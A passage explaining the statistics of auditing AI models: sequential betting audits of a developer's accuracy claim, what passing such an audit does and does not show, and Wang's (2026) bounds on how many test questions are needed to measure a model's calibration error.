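If the model is right exactly 90% of the time, the auditor breaks even on average, since 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 ≈ 1. If the model does better, the auditor tends to lose money. In either case, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however the auditor picks the questions and whenever the audit stops. Three wrong answers in a row would turn $1 into $27, which is enough to reject the developer's claim at the 5% level. Zhou and colleagues report that their methods can sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

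Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass shows only that this auditor's strategy did not keep finding groups below the threshold. To conclude that no such group exists, an overseer has to assume that the auditor would have found one given enough questions. The method also covers only groups above a chosen size, so it could miss failures scattered thinly across many kinds of question. Because the auditor deliberately looks for difficult cases, the results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users will see a failure.

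### Errors in a model's stated confidence

Some overseers would accept a model that makes mistakes if it gave reliable warnings of them. If a model assigns 95% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and gets 900 right, its confidence is too high by five percentage points. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves limits on how well anyone can measure calibration error.

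With m randomly chosen test questions and a model that is wrong on a share ε (epsilon) of them, the typical error of even the best method is roughly

(L × ε ÷ m)^(1/3)

where L describes how sharply the calibration error can change as the model's confidence changes. Because of the cube root, measuring calibration twice as precisely takes eight times as many questions, compared with four times as many for an average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions, Wang estimates that the smallest measurable difference is about 2.8 percentage points for calibration and 0.6 points for accuracy.

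As a model improves, the calibration errors that matter become smaller. To measure them to within the model's error rate, ε, an overseer needs L ÷ ε² questions, so halving the error rate quadruples the number needed. Detecting such an error takes fewer questions, but still on the order of 1 ÷ ε, enough to expect about one wrong answer. Wang also shows that an auditor who can choose which confidence levels to test needs fewer questions.

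Wang summarizes the paper's result as "better models are harder to audit." The theorems support this for calibration but don't limit the counting of dangerous answers, where the rule of three and its extensions still apply. Wang also proves that without correct answers to compare with, no method can guarantee a good estimate of calibration, even if it uses another language model as the judge. This is because two models could give identical answers with identical confidence to two sets of questions, and be right about one set and wrong about the other. A judge that knows the subject can still be useful because it can supply many of the correct answers itself, but an overseer has to check some of its verdicts against answers known to be correct.
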